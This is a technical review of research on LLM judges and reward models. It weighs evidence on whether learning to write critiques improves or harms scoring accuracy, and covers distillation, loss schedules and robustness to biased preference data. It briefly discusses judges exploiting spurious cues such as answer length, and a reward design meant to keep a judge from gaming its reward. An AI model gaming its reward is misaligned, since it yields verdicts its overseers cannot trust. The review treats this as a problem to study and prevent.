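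In the third stage the judge learns to predict its own text, so the critique loss adds little new information. Ankner and colleagues kept it to preserve the judge's ability to write critiques and stop it from overfitting to the scores. They tried critique weights (λ) of 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and found that 1.25 worked best for the smaller judge and 0.75 for the larger. They didn't try a weight of zero, so their results don't separate the effect of the joint loss from the effect of writing a critique before scoring.

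Ankner and colleagues trained the score-only models on the same answers and labels as the critique-writing judges, and tuned their learning rates separately. On RewardBench, the critique-writing judges were more accurate by 4.65 percentage points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B, with gains in all four categories. In chat and safety, the 8B judge beat the 70B score-only model. When the judges picked the best of 16 answers, the win rate of the chosen answers rose by 1.84 points for the 8B judge and 0.89 for the 70B judge.

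Skipping the second stage, so that the reward head learned from the 405B model's critiques, lowered RewardBench scores by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. That drop leaves the 8B judge about a point worse than a model that writes no critiques. The 70B judge would still be 2.8 points ahead.

If the benefit comes from extra computation, one might expect more computation to increase it. Ankner and colleagues had their judges write up to 16 critiques of each answer and averaged the resulting scores. Only the reasoning category improved, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. Within that category, accuracy rose steadily only on answers of one or two sentences, and it fell on longer answers once the number of critiques passed eight. Averaging also did not improve the best-of-16 win rate. These results suggest that the benefit runs out quickly, but they don't refute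 the mechanism, because 16 separate critiques are not the same as one longer, more careful critique.

A later result is less favourable to this view. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge called Con-J to write a rationale and then a verdict. A version that wrote only the verdict was about as accurate, with no significant difference in creative writing, maths or code. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers already contained worked reasoning, which left the judge little to work out. That may be right for their data, but it is hard to reconcile with the gains Ankner and colleagues found in reasoning, where the answers often contain worked reasoning too.

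### Better features with no critique at scoring time

The idea that explanations can improve a network's features is older than judges that write critiques. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) describes agents trained with reinforcement learning that also learned to predict explanations in words. Predicting the explanations worked better than receiving them as input, and the agents needed no explanations after training.

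*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a paper on the safety of generated audio and video, gives a theory of how learning to write explanations can improve a classifier. The classifier's output heads never read its written explanations, so the explanation loss has no gradient on those heads and can affect the classification only through the shared weights. It improves the classification if the gradients of the two objectives are aligned and the training step is small enough. The (3, 3) gradient meets that condition, but only an experiment can show whether a real judge does.

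Yang and colleagues ran such an experiment on image editing. Their judge starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, and scores an edited image against the original and the instruction. To make the training critiques, they gave GPT-5 the score already assigned to each edit and had it write a justification, with tags linking its remarks to regions of the image. They trained further judges on the same images and preference labels, changing only the text that the language head learned to write. The table gives the judges' accuracy on two image-edit judging benchmarks.

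| Text the judge learned to write | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ranking loss only) | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Short neutral captions | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Critiques written to justify the score | 85.1% | 69.3% |
| The same critiques, shuffled between samples | 68.3% | 59.2% |

None of these judges writes anything when it scores an edit, so extra computation during scoring can't explain the differences. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence for better shared features.

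The captions describe the two images and the change between them without judging the edit's quality, yet they produced 3.1 of the 5.9 points gained on EditReward-Bench. About half of the benefit may therefore come from learning to describe pictures. The captions were also short, so some of the remaining gap could reflect the amount of text rather than its evaluative content. Hiding the score from GPT-5 lowered performance by only 1.1 points, which is reassuring because a critique written to justify a known score can leak that score to the judge.

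Yang and colleagues also varied the critique weight α.

| Critique weight α | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.3 | 83.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 84.3% | 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 85.1% | 69.3% |
| 0.9 | 84.7% | 70.9% |

Most of the gain is present by α = 0.3. Between 0.7 and 0.9, accuracy falls by 0.4 points on one benchmark and rises by 1.6 on the other. The drop may be noise, because the scores average five evaluation runs, which doesn't capture how much a judge's accuracy varies with retraining. At α = 0.9, with only a tenth of the weight on ranking, the judge still ranks edits 5.5 points better on EditReward-Bench than one trained on ranking alone, which is hard to reconcile with strong competition between the objectives. The ranking loss also fell faster and more smoothly in training whenever α was above zero.

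The improvement carried over to training an image editor, OmniGen2. When Yang and colleagues used their jointly trained judge as the reward, the editor's score on GEdit-Bench rose from 6.42 to 7.42. With the ranking-only judge, it rose to 7.24. On ImageEdit-Bench, its score rose from 3.44 to 3.94 with the jointly trained judge and to 3.67 with the ranking-only one.

### What the effective-rank result adds

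To find out what had changed inside the backbone, Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each input. Each list can have thousands of entries, but the lists for different images may vary in only a few directions. Singular value decomposition finds those directions and gives each one a size. Write p_i for the share of the total size that belongs to direction i. The usual definition of effective rank is then

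effective rank = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

If four directions are equal in size, each has a share of 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

The ranking-only judge had an effective rank of 46.9, and the jointly trained judge had 91.8. Yang and colleagues interpret this to mean that critique training stops the backbone from collapsing onto shallow features. This is plausible because a backbone trained only to rank can discard any information it doesn't need to order the edits, whereas a critique that mentions a blurred edge or a misplaced shadow requires it to keep track of edges and shadows.

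But a higher effective rank isn't better in itself, since random noise also spreads out in every direction. A network that has to produce varied text may need more directions, whether or not they help it score. The judge trained on shuffled critiques would be a good test, because it also learned to produce varied text but scored badly. If its effective rank were high too, the measure would not explain accuracy. Yang and colleagues don't report its effective rank. The caption-trained judge's listed H of 4.10 would give an effective rank of about 60, but the listed effective rank is 78.7. Either value puts that judge between the other two.

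### Resistance to biased preference data

Con-J tests the idea without a stronger teacher. Ye and colleagues started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and had it judge each pair of answers eight times. They also prompted it twice with a hint, once naming the better answer and once naming the worse, to get both correct and incorrect judgments of every pair. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the correct judgments. The loss included an imitation term with a weight of one millionth.

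Con-J was more accurate than a score-only model trained on the same preferences, but the difference was significant only in creative writing, where Con-J's accuracy was 72.4% and the score-only model's was 69.4%. In maths, the figures were 85.0% and 84.8%. Training the model just to imitate its own correct judgments raised its maths accuracy only slightly, from 63.4% to 64.2%.

The clearer benefit appeared when the preference data was misleading. Ye and colleagues took maths problems where the preferred answer was right and the other was wrong. In a chosen share of the training pairs, they had GPT-4o pad the preferred answer with a restatement. A judge could then get those pairs right by picking the longer answer without checking any maths. In a second version, the false clue was informal wording instead of length. They tested the judges on pairs with the clue reversed, so a judge relying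 on it would do badly.

Judges trained to write rationales were less affected by the alterations. The version without rationales did significantly worse on the reversed pairs once the altered share passed about a fifth for wording or a third for length. On the unaltered test set, the two versions had similar average accuracy but differed on pairs where the better answer was the shorter one. After training in which every preferred answer was padded, the judge with rationales was right on 58.7% of these pairs and the judge without them on 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

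Ye and colleagues argue that the rationale works as a regularizer. The rule "pick the longer answer" predicts the verdict on every padded pair but doesn't help predict a sentence about a calculation error, so training on rationales encourages the network to keep features that track calculation. They offer this as motivation for the method, not as proof. The experiment removed rationales from both training and scoring, so the robustness could come from better features or from the extra computation. The source matters less than the robustness itself to a developer who plans to generate critiques when scoring anyway, because real preference data often favours longer answers.

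### Training on critiques alone

If critique training really builds skills that scoring needs, a model that learns only to write critiques should become a better judge. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports this result. Its method, refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO), rewards a critique for the revisions it leads to:

1. The critic writes four critiques of an answer.
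2. The model that gave the answer writes five revisions in response to each critique.
3. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct compares each revision with the original answer twice, swapping their order the second time.
4. The reward for the critique is the average result, with a win for the revision counting 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Seven wins and three losses give a reward of 0.7.

The five critics in the study were not trained to choose between two answers, but their accuracy on RewardBench still rose. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 69.7% to 77.6%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat from 59.5% to 67.1%. The smallest gain among the five was 4.1 points.

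A comparison method in the same study did worse. It used the same 72B model to pick the better of two critiques, then trained the critic on those choices with DPO. This raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points for three of the critics but lowered it for the other two, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which fell to 65.6%. Critique training evidently doesn't improve scoring with every training target. It helped most when the critic was rewarded for critiques that led to better answers.

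One complication is that each of RCO's rewards is an average of a much larger model's preferences between two answers, and RewardBench tests exactly this kind of choice. The critic gets information about these preferences indirectly, through the revisions. In a further version of RCO, the critic itself compared the revisions, and its critiques led to revisions about as good as those from critics with stronger teachers. This result does not show whether the critic also became more accurate at choosing between answers.

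### How much of the gain is distillation

Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, could account for much of the evidence. A preference label gives a judge at most one bit of information about a pair of answers, whereas a critique by a 405-billion-parameter model can identify the line of a proof that is wrong. Ankner and colleagues trained their score-only models without these critiques, so the comparison changed both the training objective and the amount of help from the teacher. A fairer comparison would have also given the score-only models the teacher's knowledge, for example as numerical grades for each aspect of an answer.

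The same 405B model also chose the preferred answers in the training data and judged the head-to-head comparisons between best-of-16 answers. The win rates from those comparisons therefore partly measure agreement with the teacher. The RewardBench results are less affected by this problem because the benchmark's labels come from elsewhere.

Some developers avoid such critiques. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons of answers about images, with long rationales written by GPT. The judge's developers discarded the rationales, partly to avoid bias from distillation, and trained it by reinforcement learning on the preference labels.

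The objection is harder to apply to the image-editing judge. GPT-5 scores 75.5% on EditReward-Bench, below the ranking-only judge's 79.2%, so a judge that just copied GPT-5's verdicts would have got worse. But a teacher that is a mediocre judge can still be good at describing pictures, and the captions, which GPT-5 also wrote, suggest that this skill explains part of the improvement.

Gains tend to be smaller or less consistent when the critiques don't come from a stronger model. Con-J had a 3-point advantage in creative writing but almost none in maths. Li and colleagues' training data included 12,000 critiques written by people. Fine-tuning on these lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 61.4%, but raised Gemma3-12B's from 63.1% to 65.2%. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studies models that solve problems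 instead of judging answers. Adding a reward for clearer or more causally relevant explanations left accuracy level with outcome-only training. The paper notes that such rewards add no information about the task, and that they didn't reliably help when the base model almost never got the answer right.

Ye and colleagues also compared better and worse rationales. They trained one judge on 3,181 pairs whose rationales GPT-4o had rated highly, and another on the same number with lower ratings. The first reached 67.6% accuracy and the second 64.3%. The gap suggests that good critiques make better judges, though the result again relies on a stronger model, since GPT-4o rated the rationales. The highly rated rationales may also have come from clearer problems, in which case the first judge simply had cleaner data.

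Distillation probably explains a good part of the 4-to-8-point gains, which limits how much of the improvement can be credited to learning to critique. A developer with access to a strong teacher benefits from the method either way, but one whose judge is already as good as any available teacher should expect less. The teacher-free results suggest a modest gain or no change, with an occasional loss.

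### When critique training lowers accuracy

When Yang and colleagues trained the judge on shuffled critiques, it scored 10.9 points lower on EditReward-Bench and 6.0 points lower on MMRB2 than with no critiques. The critiques had the same wording as in the successful run, but each was paired with a different image. A judge can lower its loss on such text only by learning how critiques generally sound or by memorizing which text goes with which image, and ten passes over the data gave it plenty of opportunity to memorize. Neither helps it tell a good edit from a bad one. The result rules out the idea that any text would have served as a regularizer, and it also means that a critique objective can seriously damage scoring.

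Shuffling is an extreme case, but critiques from weak models can also lower accuracy. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) describes reward models trained on preference data supplemented with critiques from various language models. For a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 54.5% to 75.0%. Critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43.1%, and lowered safety accuracy from 60.0% to 38.8%. They raised accuracy on ordinary chat from 20.1% to 56.7%, though a starting point so far below chance suggests that something else was wrong with that model. Critiques from the same weak model caused no such drops in a reward model built on a 35-billion-parameter base, whose reasoning accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.9%.

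Fine-tuning on human critiques can also lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B's average fell after such training, largely because its accuracy dropped from 52.3% to 46.2% on RewardBench 2 and from 69.9% to 65.1% on RM-Bench, but its accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark rose by almost 5 points. Accurate critiques of one kind of answer may teach a small model little about another kind. Different critique data might have avoided the loss on RewardBench 2, so that drop alone doesn't show that explaining and scoring compete for the backbone's capacity.

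### Whether the critiques got worse

Higher scoring accuracy is evidence that learning to critique does not harm the scores, but the preference loss could still make the critiques worse. The direct test would be to train the same base model on the same critiques without a preference objective, then compare its critiques with those of the jointly trained judge. The main studies either tested critiques in other ways or did not test them.

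| Study | Test of the critiques | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ankner and colleagues | None beyond printed examples | Nothing |
| Yang and colleagues | Using them to correct image edits | The uncorrected edits |
| Ye and colleagues | Ratings by GPT-4o and by people | The untrained model |
| *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* | Using them to revise answers | Untrained critics and other critique training |
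| Li and colleagues | Agreement with human critiques, and revisions | Judges trained by other methods |

RCO trains critics without a separate scoring objective but does not compare them with a jointly trained judge. Ankner et al. and Yang et al. train judges jointly, but neither paper compares them with a model trained only to critique.

Yang and colleagues show that their judge's critiques are usable. When OmniGen2 corrected its edits with this feedback, its average GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.42 to 6.78, and two other editing models also improved. They report larger gains for the edits that began with the lowest scores, up to 2.39 points. Some of that gain would be expected whatever the feedback, since an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The experiment also did not test the editor retrying without a critique.

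In Ye and colleagues' study, people rated the correctness of Con-J's rationales at 3.47 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the untrained model. The rationales also helped a weaker judge pick the right answer more often. However, their consistency with the verdict fell from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3, and it kept falling as training continued and accuracy rose. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on verdict labels improves the verdicts faster than the reasoning. Because these comparisons are with an untrained model, they don't show whether Con-J's rationales are better or worse than those of a model trained only to explain.

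Li and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison. On Gemma3-12B, removing the reward for critique quality lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 68.2%, with losses on six of the seven benchmarks. The share of correct verdicts with an unreliable critique also rose, from 17.1% to 25.8%. Rewarding good critiques therefore improved both the verdicts and the critiques, which agrees with the finding in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that rewarding reasons as well as verdicts produces more accurate judges than rewarding verdicts alone. Li and colleagues didn't test removing the verdict reward, so its effect on the critiques remains unclear. Another of their judges learned by imitating the human critiques, and its critiques agreed less well with human ones than those of the full method. But that judge had a fifth of the data and no reinforcement learning, so the difference can't be attributed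 to the verdict reward alone.

The examples printed by Ankner and colleagues give reason to check critique quality rather than assume it. One problem asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, and the wrong answer in the pair is −1. The 8B judge's critique of the wrong answer calls −1 the only valid solution, but twice the reciprocal of −1, less one, is −3. The judge still scored the correct answer higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149. A single example can't establish whether joint training caused the error in the critique. The first stage of training produces a model that has learned only to write critiques, and grading its critiques alongside those of the finished judge would help by showing whether the later stages had made them worse.

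## The view that the two objectives compete and must be balanced or separated

Some developers expect the critique and preference objectives to compete, even when training on both improves the judge. They have proposed two kinds of remedy. One keeps a single network and sets the weight of each objective at each stage of training. The other uses one model to write the critique and another to produce the score.

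### Why the objectives may need different amounts of training

Yu and colleagues list "conflicting objectives" among the obstacles to Critic-RM, their self-critiquing judge. They give two reasons for the conflict. The first is that critiques are text and scores are numbers, which is a weak reason on its own because a difference in output format doesn't mean the gradients oppose each other. The second is that critique writing benefits from repeated training on varied critiques, while a reward model tends to overfit after one pass over its data.

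The preference loss makes this kind of overfitting likely. By the second pass, the pairs with the most influence are the ones the judge still gets wrong. Many of these are mislabelled, and the judge can lower its loss by memorizing the annotators' mistakes. A critique of several hundred tokens is harder to memorize, and a second critique of the same answer in different words gives the model something new to predict.

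*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* reports the same problem in its reward models, which overfitted when trained for more than one pass over 5,000 pairs. But Yang and colleagues trained an image-editing judge for ten passes over its data with fixed weights, and the critique loss still improved its accuracy.

### The Critic-RM schedule

Critic-RM starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and uses no stronger teacher. The recipe has four steps:

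1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each.
2. The developers drop every pair in which the chosen answer's average score isn't higher than the rejected answer's.
3. The model either summarizes the ten critiques into new ones or grades them, in which case the developers keep the best two.
4. The same model then trains on the joint loss for two epochs (passes over the data).

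The joint loss is λ · L_crit + (1 − λ) · L_pref. The weight λ stays at 1 for the first epoch, then falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the second.

| Point in training | Weight on critiques | Weight on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| First epoch | 1 | 0 |
| Second epoch, a tenth of the way through | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Second epoch, halfway | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| End of second epoch | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The judge therefore learns from each preference label only once, and the last labels count about ten times as much as those a tenth of the way through the second epoch.

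Yu and colleagues tried a constant weight and a reversed schedule that emphasized preferences first and critiques later. Both lowered accuracy on RewardBench. Two epochs of critique training worked better than one, and further epochs helped little.

These comparisons are weaker evidence of competition than they may seem. With a constant weight, the judge trains on every preference label twice, so it could overfit even if the critique loss did no harm. Training a score-only model for two epochs would show how much of the drop comes from repetition alone. The reversed schedule is more informative. The critique loss keeps changing the backbone after the reward head has been fitted to it, which could easily make the scores less accurate. But that would be later training overwriting earlier training, which can happen when two objectives are trained in sequence even if they conflict little when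 trained together.

Yu and colleagues infer the competition from this training behaviour. They didn't measure the angle between the critique and preference gradients.

The schedule would be an odd choice if the conflict were severe. With the conflicting gradients from the earlier worked example, (1, 0) for the score and (−3, 3) for the critique, a small step lowers the preference loss only when λ is below 0.25. λ doesn't get that low until 83% of the way through the second epoch, so the judge would get worse at scoring for most of that epoch. Real gradients change during training and the scales of the losses are arbitrary, so this calculation can't rule out conflict, but it suggests that Critic-RM succeeds because its objectives are at least fairly compatible.

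### What the scores gained

Yu and colleagues retrained the alternatives using the same preference pairs and 70B model. In Critique-out-Loud, designed by Ankner and colleagues, a judge writes a critique and then scores the answer.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
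| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

The paper reports a 3.7 to 4.7% improvement over the score-only model, but these are relative figures. The gain is 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The 0.8-point fall on ordinary chat is too small to count as a drawback, because it amounts to only three of the 358 comparisons in that category.

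More than half of the overall gain comes from safety. The judge gets different instructions for different kinds of question, and the safety instructions state that the better answer should refuse harmful requests and shouldn't refuse harmless ones. A score-only model that reads just the prompt and the answer doesn't get these rules. Some of the ten-point gain on safety may therefore come from the instructions rather than from how well the schedule balances the objectives.

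Cleaner data probably explains another part. Critic-RM did poorly when Yu and colleagues skipped the filtering step, especially on the deliberately tricky chat questions. In the first version of the paper, they add that removing noisy pairs improved the score-only model too.

Another test fits the overfitting account well. In RewardBench's maths questions, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. The two sets format the final answer differently, so a judge can use the format to pick the correct solution without checking any maths. When Yu and colleagues gave the wrong solutions the same format as the right ones, the score-only model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while that of Critic-RM with ranked critiques fell only from 82.1% to 81.7%.

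### What happened to the critiques

Yu and colleagues tested the critiques on CriticBench, which contains answers by 17 language models to 3,825 questions. One measure is how well a critic distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, reported as an F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed errors. This is closer to scoring accuracy than to explanation quality. The other measure, which is more useful here, is how many answers are correct after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revises them with the help of the critiques.

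| Critic | Telling right from wrong (F1) | Correct after revision, all questions (%) | Correct after revision, commonsense questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, before judge training | 80.8 | 67.0 | 59.3 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 81.9 | 69.6 | 50.2 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 88.3 | 74.3 | 57.0 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 87.9 | 73.9 | 57.4 |

Overall, Critic-RM improved both its scoring and the usefulness of its critiques, but commonsense questions were an exception. All three trained judges became better at recognizing wrong answers to these questions (the F1 score rose from 65.5 to between 70 and 75), yet their critiques led to fewer correct revisions than those of the untrained model. For Critique-out-Loud, the drop was 9 points. We would expect this pattern if the two objectives competed, but it comes from one of five categories, and the comparison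 is with an untrained model, not with one trained only on critiques.

Yu and colleagues tested the alternative schedules only on RewardBench accuracy. A constant weight might have produced better critiques but lower accuracy, and this experiment would not have revealed that trade-off.

A more accurate score doesn't guarantee a sound critique either. One test prompt asks for "a time when you had to make a difficult decision", and both answers tell an invented story about being a project manager. Critic-RM correctly scores the preferred answer higher, at 0.97 to 0.07. Its critique of the other answer is right that the story describes solving a problem, not making a decision. But the critique also counts being fictional as a flaw, though the preferred answer is fictional too.

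### Leaving the critique writer frozen

If the two objectives compete for shared weights, the surest remedy is to give each its own. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantitative LLM Judges* that training a language model to write a numerical score involves "an inherent mismatch in objectives". The usual next-token prediction loss treats the digits 1 to 5 as five unrelated symbols.

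Suppose people gave an answer 4 out of 5. One judge puts half its probability on 4 and half on 5, while another puts half on 4 and half on 1. The token loss is 0.69 for both, because each gave the correct digit a probability of one half. But the first judge's average score of 4.5 is much closer to the human score than the second's 2.5, so their squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25.

Sahoo and colleagues therefore leave the language model frozen and put a small statistical model on top. For ratings of single answers, the simplest version works as follows:

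1. The frozen judge writes an evaluation of the answer and gives it a score b.
2. An embedding model turns the evaluation into a list of numbers, φ.
3. A linear regression predicts the human score as θ · φ + θ_b · b + c, where θ, θ_b and c are learned from answers that people have already scored.

Another version predicts a probability for each possible rating, and two more handle comparisons between answers. Fitting a regression takes far less computation than changing billions of weights, and it can work with few human scores. Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with two frozen judges, Prometheus and Llama 3.1. The added regressions consistently predicted human judgments better than the original judges. They could also be more accurate than fine-tuning while using less computation, with speed-ups of about ten times.

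The regression includes the original judge's score, b, as a safeguard. If θ and c are zero and θ_b is 1, the prediction is just b, so in principle the new judge never has to be worse than the old one. This isn't guaranteed on new data. The training loss includes a penalty that pulls all the weights towards zero, including θ_b, which must be 1 to recover the original judge. With few human scores and a strong penalty, the prediction would drift towards a constant.

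Freezing the writer prevents learning to score from damaging the critiques, but it also means they can't improve. The regression's input doesn't include the answer itself, so if the critique omits an error, only the original score can reflect it.

The mismatch argument applies mainly to jointly trained judges that write their scores as text. Critic-RM and Critique-out-Loud have a separate reward head with a loss designed for comparisons, so they avoid the problem with digits while still sharing a backbone. The argument therefore supports separate outputs more strongly than separate networks.

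### Scoring with another model's critiques

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* describes a different division of labour. One language model writes a critique of each answer, and a separate reward model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and gives a score. The reward model trains only on preferences and never learns to write. It needs the critic in use as well as in training, so every score requires running two models. (Developers can also start from the other end and train a model to explain the scores of an existing reward model.)

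The study offers some support for the idea that writing critiques and scoring answers are separate skills. When asked to score the answers directly, Command R+, a 103-billion-parameter model, ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly. A 35-billion-parameter reward model that read critiques by Command R+ ranked 81.4% correctly. The comparison is lopsided, though, because Command R+ scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 and ties counted as errors, which is probably why its accuracy was so far below chance.

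Good critiques also reduced the amount of preference data needed. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques by Command R+ did about as well as one trained on 90,000 pairs without critiques. The advantage shrank as the preference data grew, and at around 200,000 pairs the two approaches performed about equally well.

The researchers also built reward models on Command R, which had already trained on a large amount of preference data, and most of the critiques they tried lowered these models' accuracy. This is the most useful result on whether the two objectives compete. Without critiques, the average over the four RewardBench categories was 69.5%. Critiques from five of six models lowered that average, with Command R+'s reducing it to 61.1%. Only GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised it, to 70.4%. On PandaLM, another set of human comparisons, critiques from all six models lowered accuracy,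 from 63.4% to between 51% and 55%.

These reward models got worse just from reading critiques. They had no critique loss, so competition between objectives can't explain the decline. When a jointly trained judge loses accuracy, the cause may therefore be the critiques it reads rather than its shared parameters, and changing the loss weights may not help.

### Joint and separate designs on the same data

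Yu and colleagues also retrained the separate design on their own data, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The first version of their paper gives results for smaller training sets as well.

| Share of training data | Score-only | Reads another model's critiques | Critique-out-Loud | Critic-RM, ranked critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| 30% | 83.6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
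| 50% | 85.9 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 90.5 |

Critique-out-Loud, which has to learn both to write critiques and to score, is within half a point of the model that only reads critiques at every size. If learning to write critiques seriously interfered with scoring, the model that only reads them should do better. There is also little sign that learning to write critiques improves the scores beyond what reading them already provides. Interference and shared learning might cancel out, but it seems more likely that both are small here.

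All three designs with critiques have their largest advantage over the score-only model when data is scarce. This fits the view that preference training overfits, since a small set of labels is easier to memorize. It also fits the simpler explanation that critiques supply information a small preference dataset lacks.

### Training on verdicts without critiques

A less drastic remedy keeps one network but leaves the critique out of some training examples, as Salesforce did when training its judges. When a judge writes both the critique and the verdict as text, a one-token verdict after a 300-token critique accounts for only about 0.3% of the average loss. Without a critique, the verdict accounts for all of it. Mixing the two kinds of example therefore gives the verdict more influence without changing any loss weights, and the judge still learns to write critiques from the examples that include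 them.

Poor critique data can also make the two objectives appear to compete. *MM-RLHF* found that human annotators' terse notes gave little benefit as critique targets. A note of a few words may add almost no information beyond the preference label, so training on it would do little to improve the scores even if the two objectives were perfectly compatible.

### When reasoning misleads the verdict

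Competition could also arise after training, if writing something before the verdict makes the verdict less accurate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models can answer either directly or after long reasoning, so the same weights can judge the same pair of answers both ways. None of the models was trained specifically as a judge.

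Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues examined individual cases and found that reasoning does harm when the judge brings irrelevant considerations into its evaluation. For example, a judge comparing two short factual answers might weigh their tone and miss that one is wrong.

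Reasoning also used more tokens than a direct verdict, between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many on the three datasets for which Zhang and colleagues report averages. They therefore trained a router, a small model that determines whether the judge should reason about each comparison.

Suppose that out of 100 comparisons, both modes get 70 right, only reasoning gets another 12 right, only the direct verdict gets another 6 right, and both fail on the remaining 12. A judge that always reasons scores 82% and one that never does scores 76%, but a router that always picked the right mode would score 88%. The actual router is imperfect, but on held-out data similar to its training data, it matched and often beat the judge that always reasoned, with about half the computation. It could only beat that judge if reasoning had changed some verdicts from right to wrong.

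This finding is limited evidence about jointly trained judges. Reasoning to reach an answer differs from writing a critique for a reader, and training a model as a judge may teach it to keep to the point. Critic-RM made its largest gain on safety, where the untrained Qwen3 judges gained least. Still, the result weakens the assumption that writing a critique before the verdict at worst wastes computation. It also suggests a form of separation that takes little computation, in which a judge gives its verdict directly on simple comparisons and writes a critique only if someone asks for one.

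### Whether the conflict is only a tuning problem

Critic-RM is the main evidence that the two objectives compete, but it can equally be read as evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. Compared with Critique-out-Loud on the same data, Critic-RM with ranked critiques scored 2.9 points higher on RewardBench, and its critiques led to 4.3 points more correct revisions. Critique-out-Loud was therefore below the Pareto front, since a better training recipe improved both scores and critiques. On this reading, the two objectives need different amounts of training, which is a scheduling problem.

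Defenders of the competition view can reply that the need for a schedule is evidence of the conflict. They accept that joint training can work, but hold that a developer who ignores the conflict will get a worse judge. This position is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that better explanations must reduce accuracy. It is also hard to tell how much the schedule contributed, because Critic-RM differs from Critique-out-Loud in its critiques and filtering too.

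Improving both outputs once does not mean that they can keep improving together. Of the two versions of Critic-RM, the one with ranked critiques is 0.9 points more accurate on RewardBench, while the one with summarized critiques leads to 0.5 points more correct revisions. Neither is better on both measures, as would be the case for two points on a Pareto front. The differences are small enough to be noise, and the versions differ in their critique data, not their loss weights. But a trade-off could begin to appear at this level of performance, even though a worse training recipe left room to improve both outputs.

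The design of the reward offers another way to limit competition. In the 1 + λq reward that Li and colleagues use, where λ is now the weight on critique quality, only a correct verdict earns credit for its critique. The grade q comes from comparing the critique with a list of key points:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it omits and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one has a grade of 6/9, or 0.67.

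Adding the two rewards would let a good critique make up for a wrong verdict. With the critique weighted by λ = 2, a wrong verdict with a critique graded 0.9 would earn 1.8, while a correct verdict with a critique graded 0.1 would earn only 1.2. Li and colleagues instead give a wrong verdict no reward, however good its critique. They adopted this rule because rewarding critiques that end in wrong verdicts could separate the reasoning from the result and encourage the judge to game the reward.

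The rule still leaves some tension when every judgment in a group is correct. GRPO then lowers the probability of the judgments with below-average critiques, including their correct verdicts, and raises the probability of the others by the same total amount. Since all the judgments end in the same verdict, the effects on the verdict should roughly cancel. With both base models that Li and colleagues tried, the judges trained this way were more accurate than those trained by competing methods on all seven benchmarks. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong and unavoidable conflict, at least when a good critique is one that covers the right points correctly.

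## The view that rewarding accuracy alone degrades the explanations

Many developers train their judges by rewarding only accurate verdicts. Critics of this practice argue that the explanations get worse while accuracy holds steady, so a developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice. They propose rewarding good explanations as well, and some report that this also makes the verdicts more accurate.

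### How easily a judge can be right for a bad reason

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the number of possible outcomes. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. A correct answer to a hard maths problem is better evidence, because a guess would almost never hit the right number.

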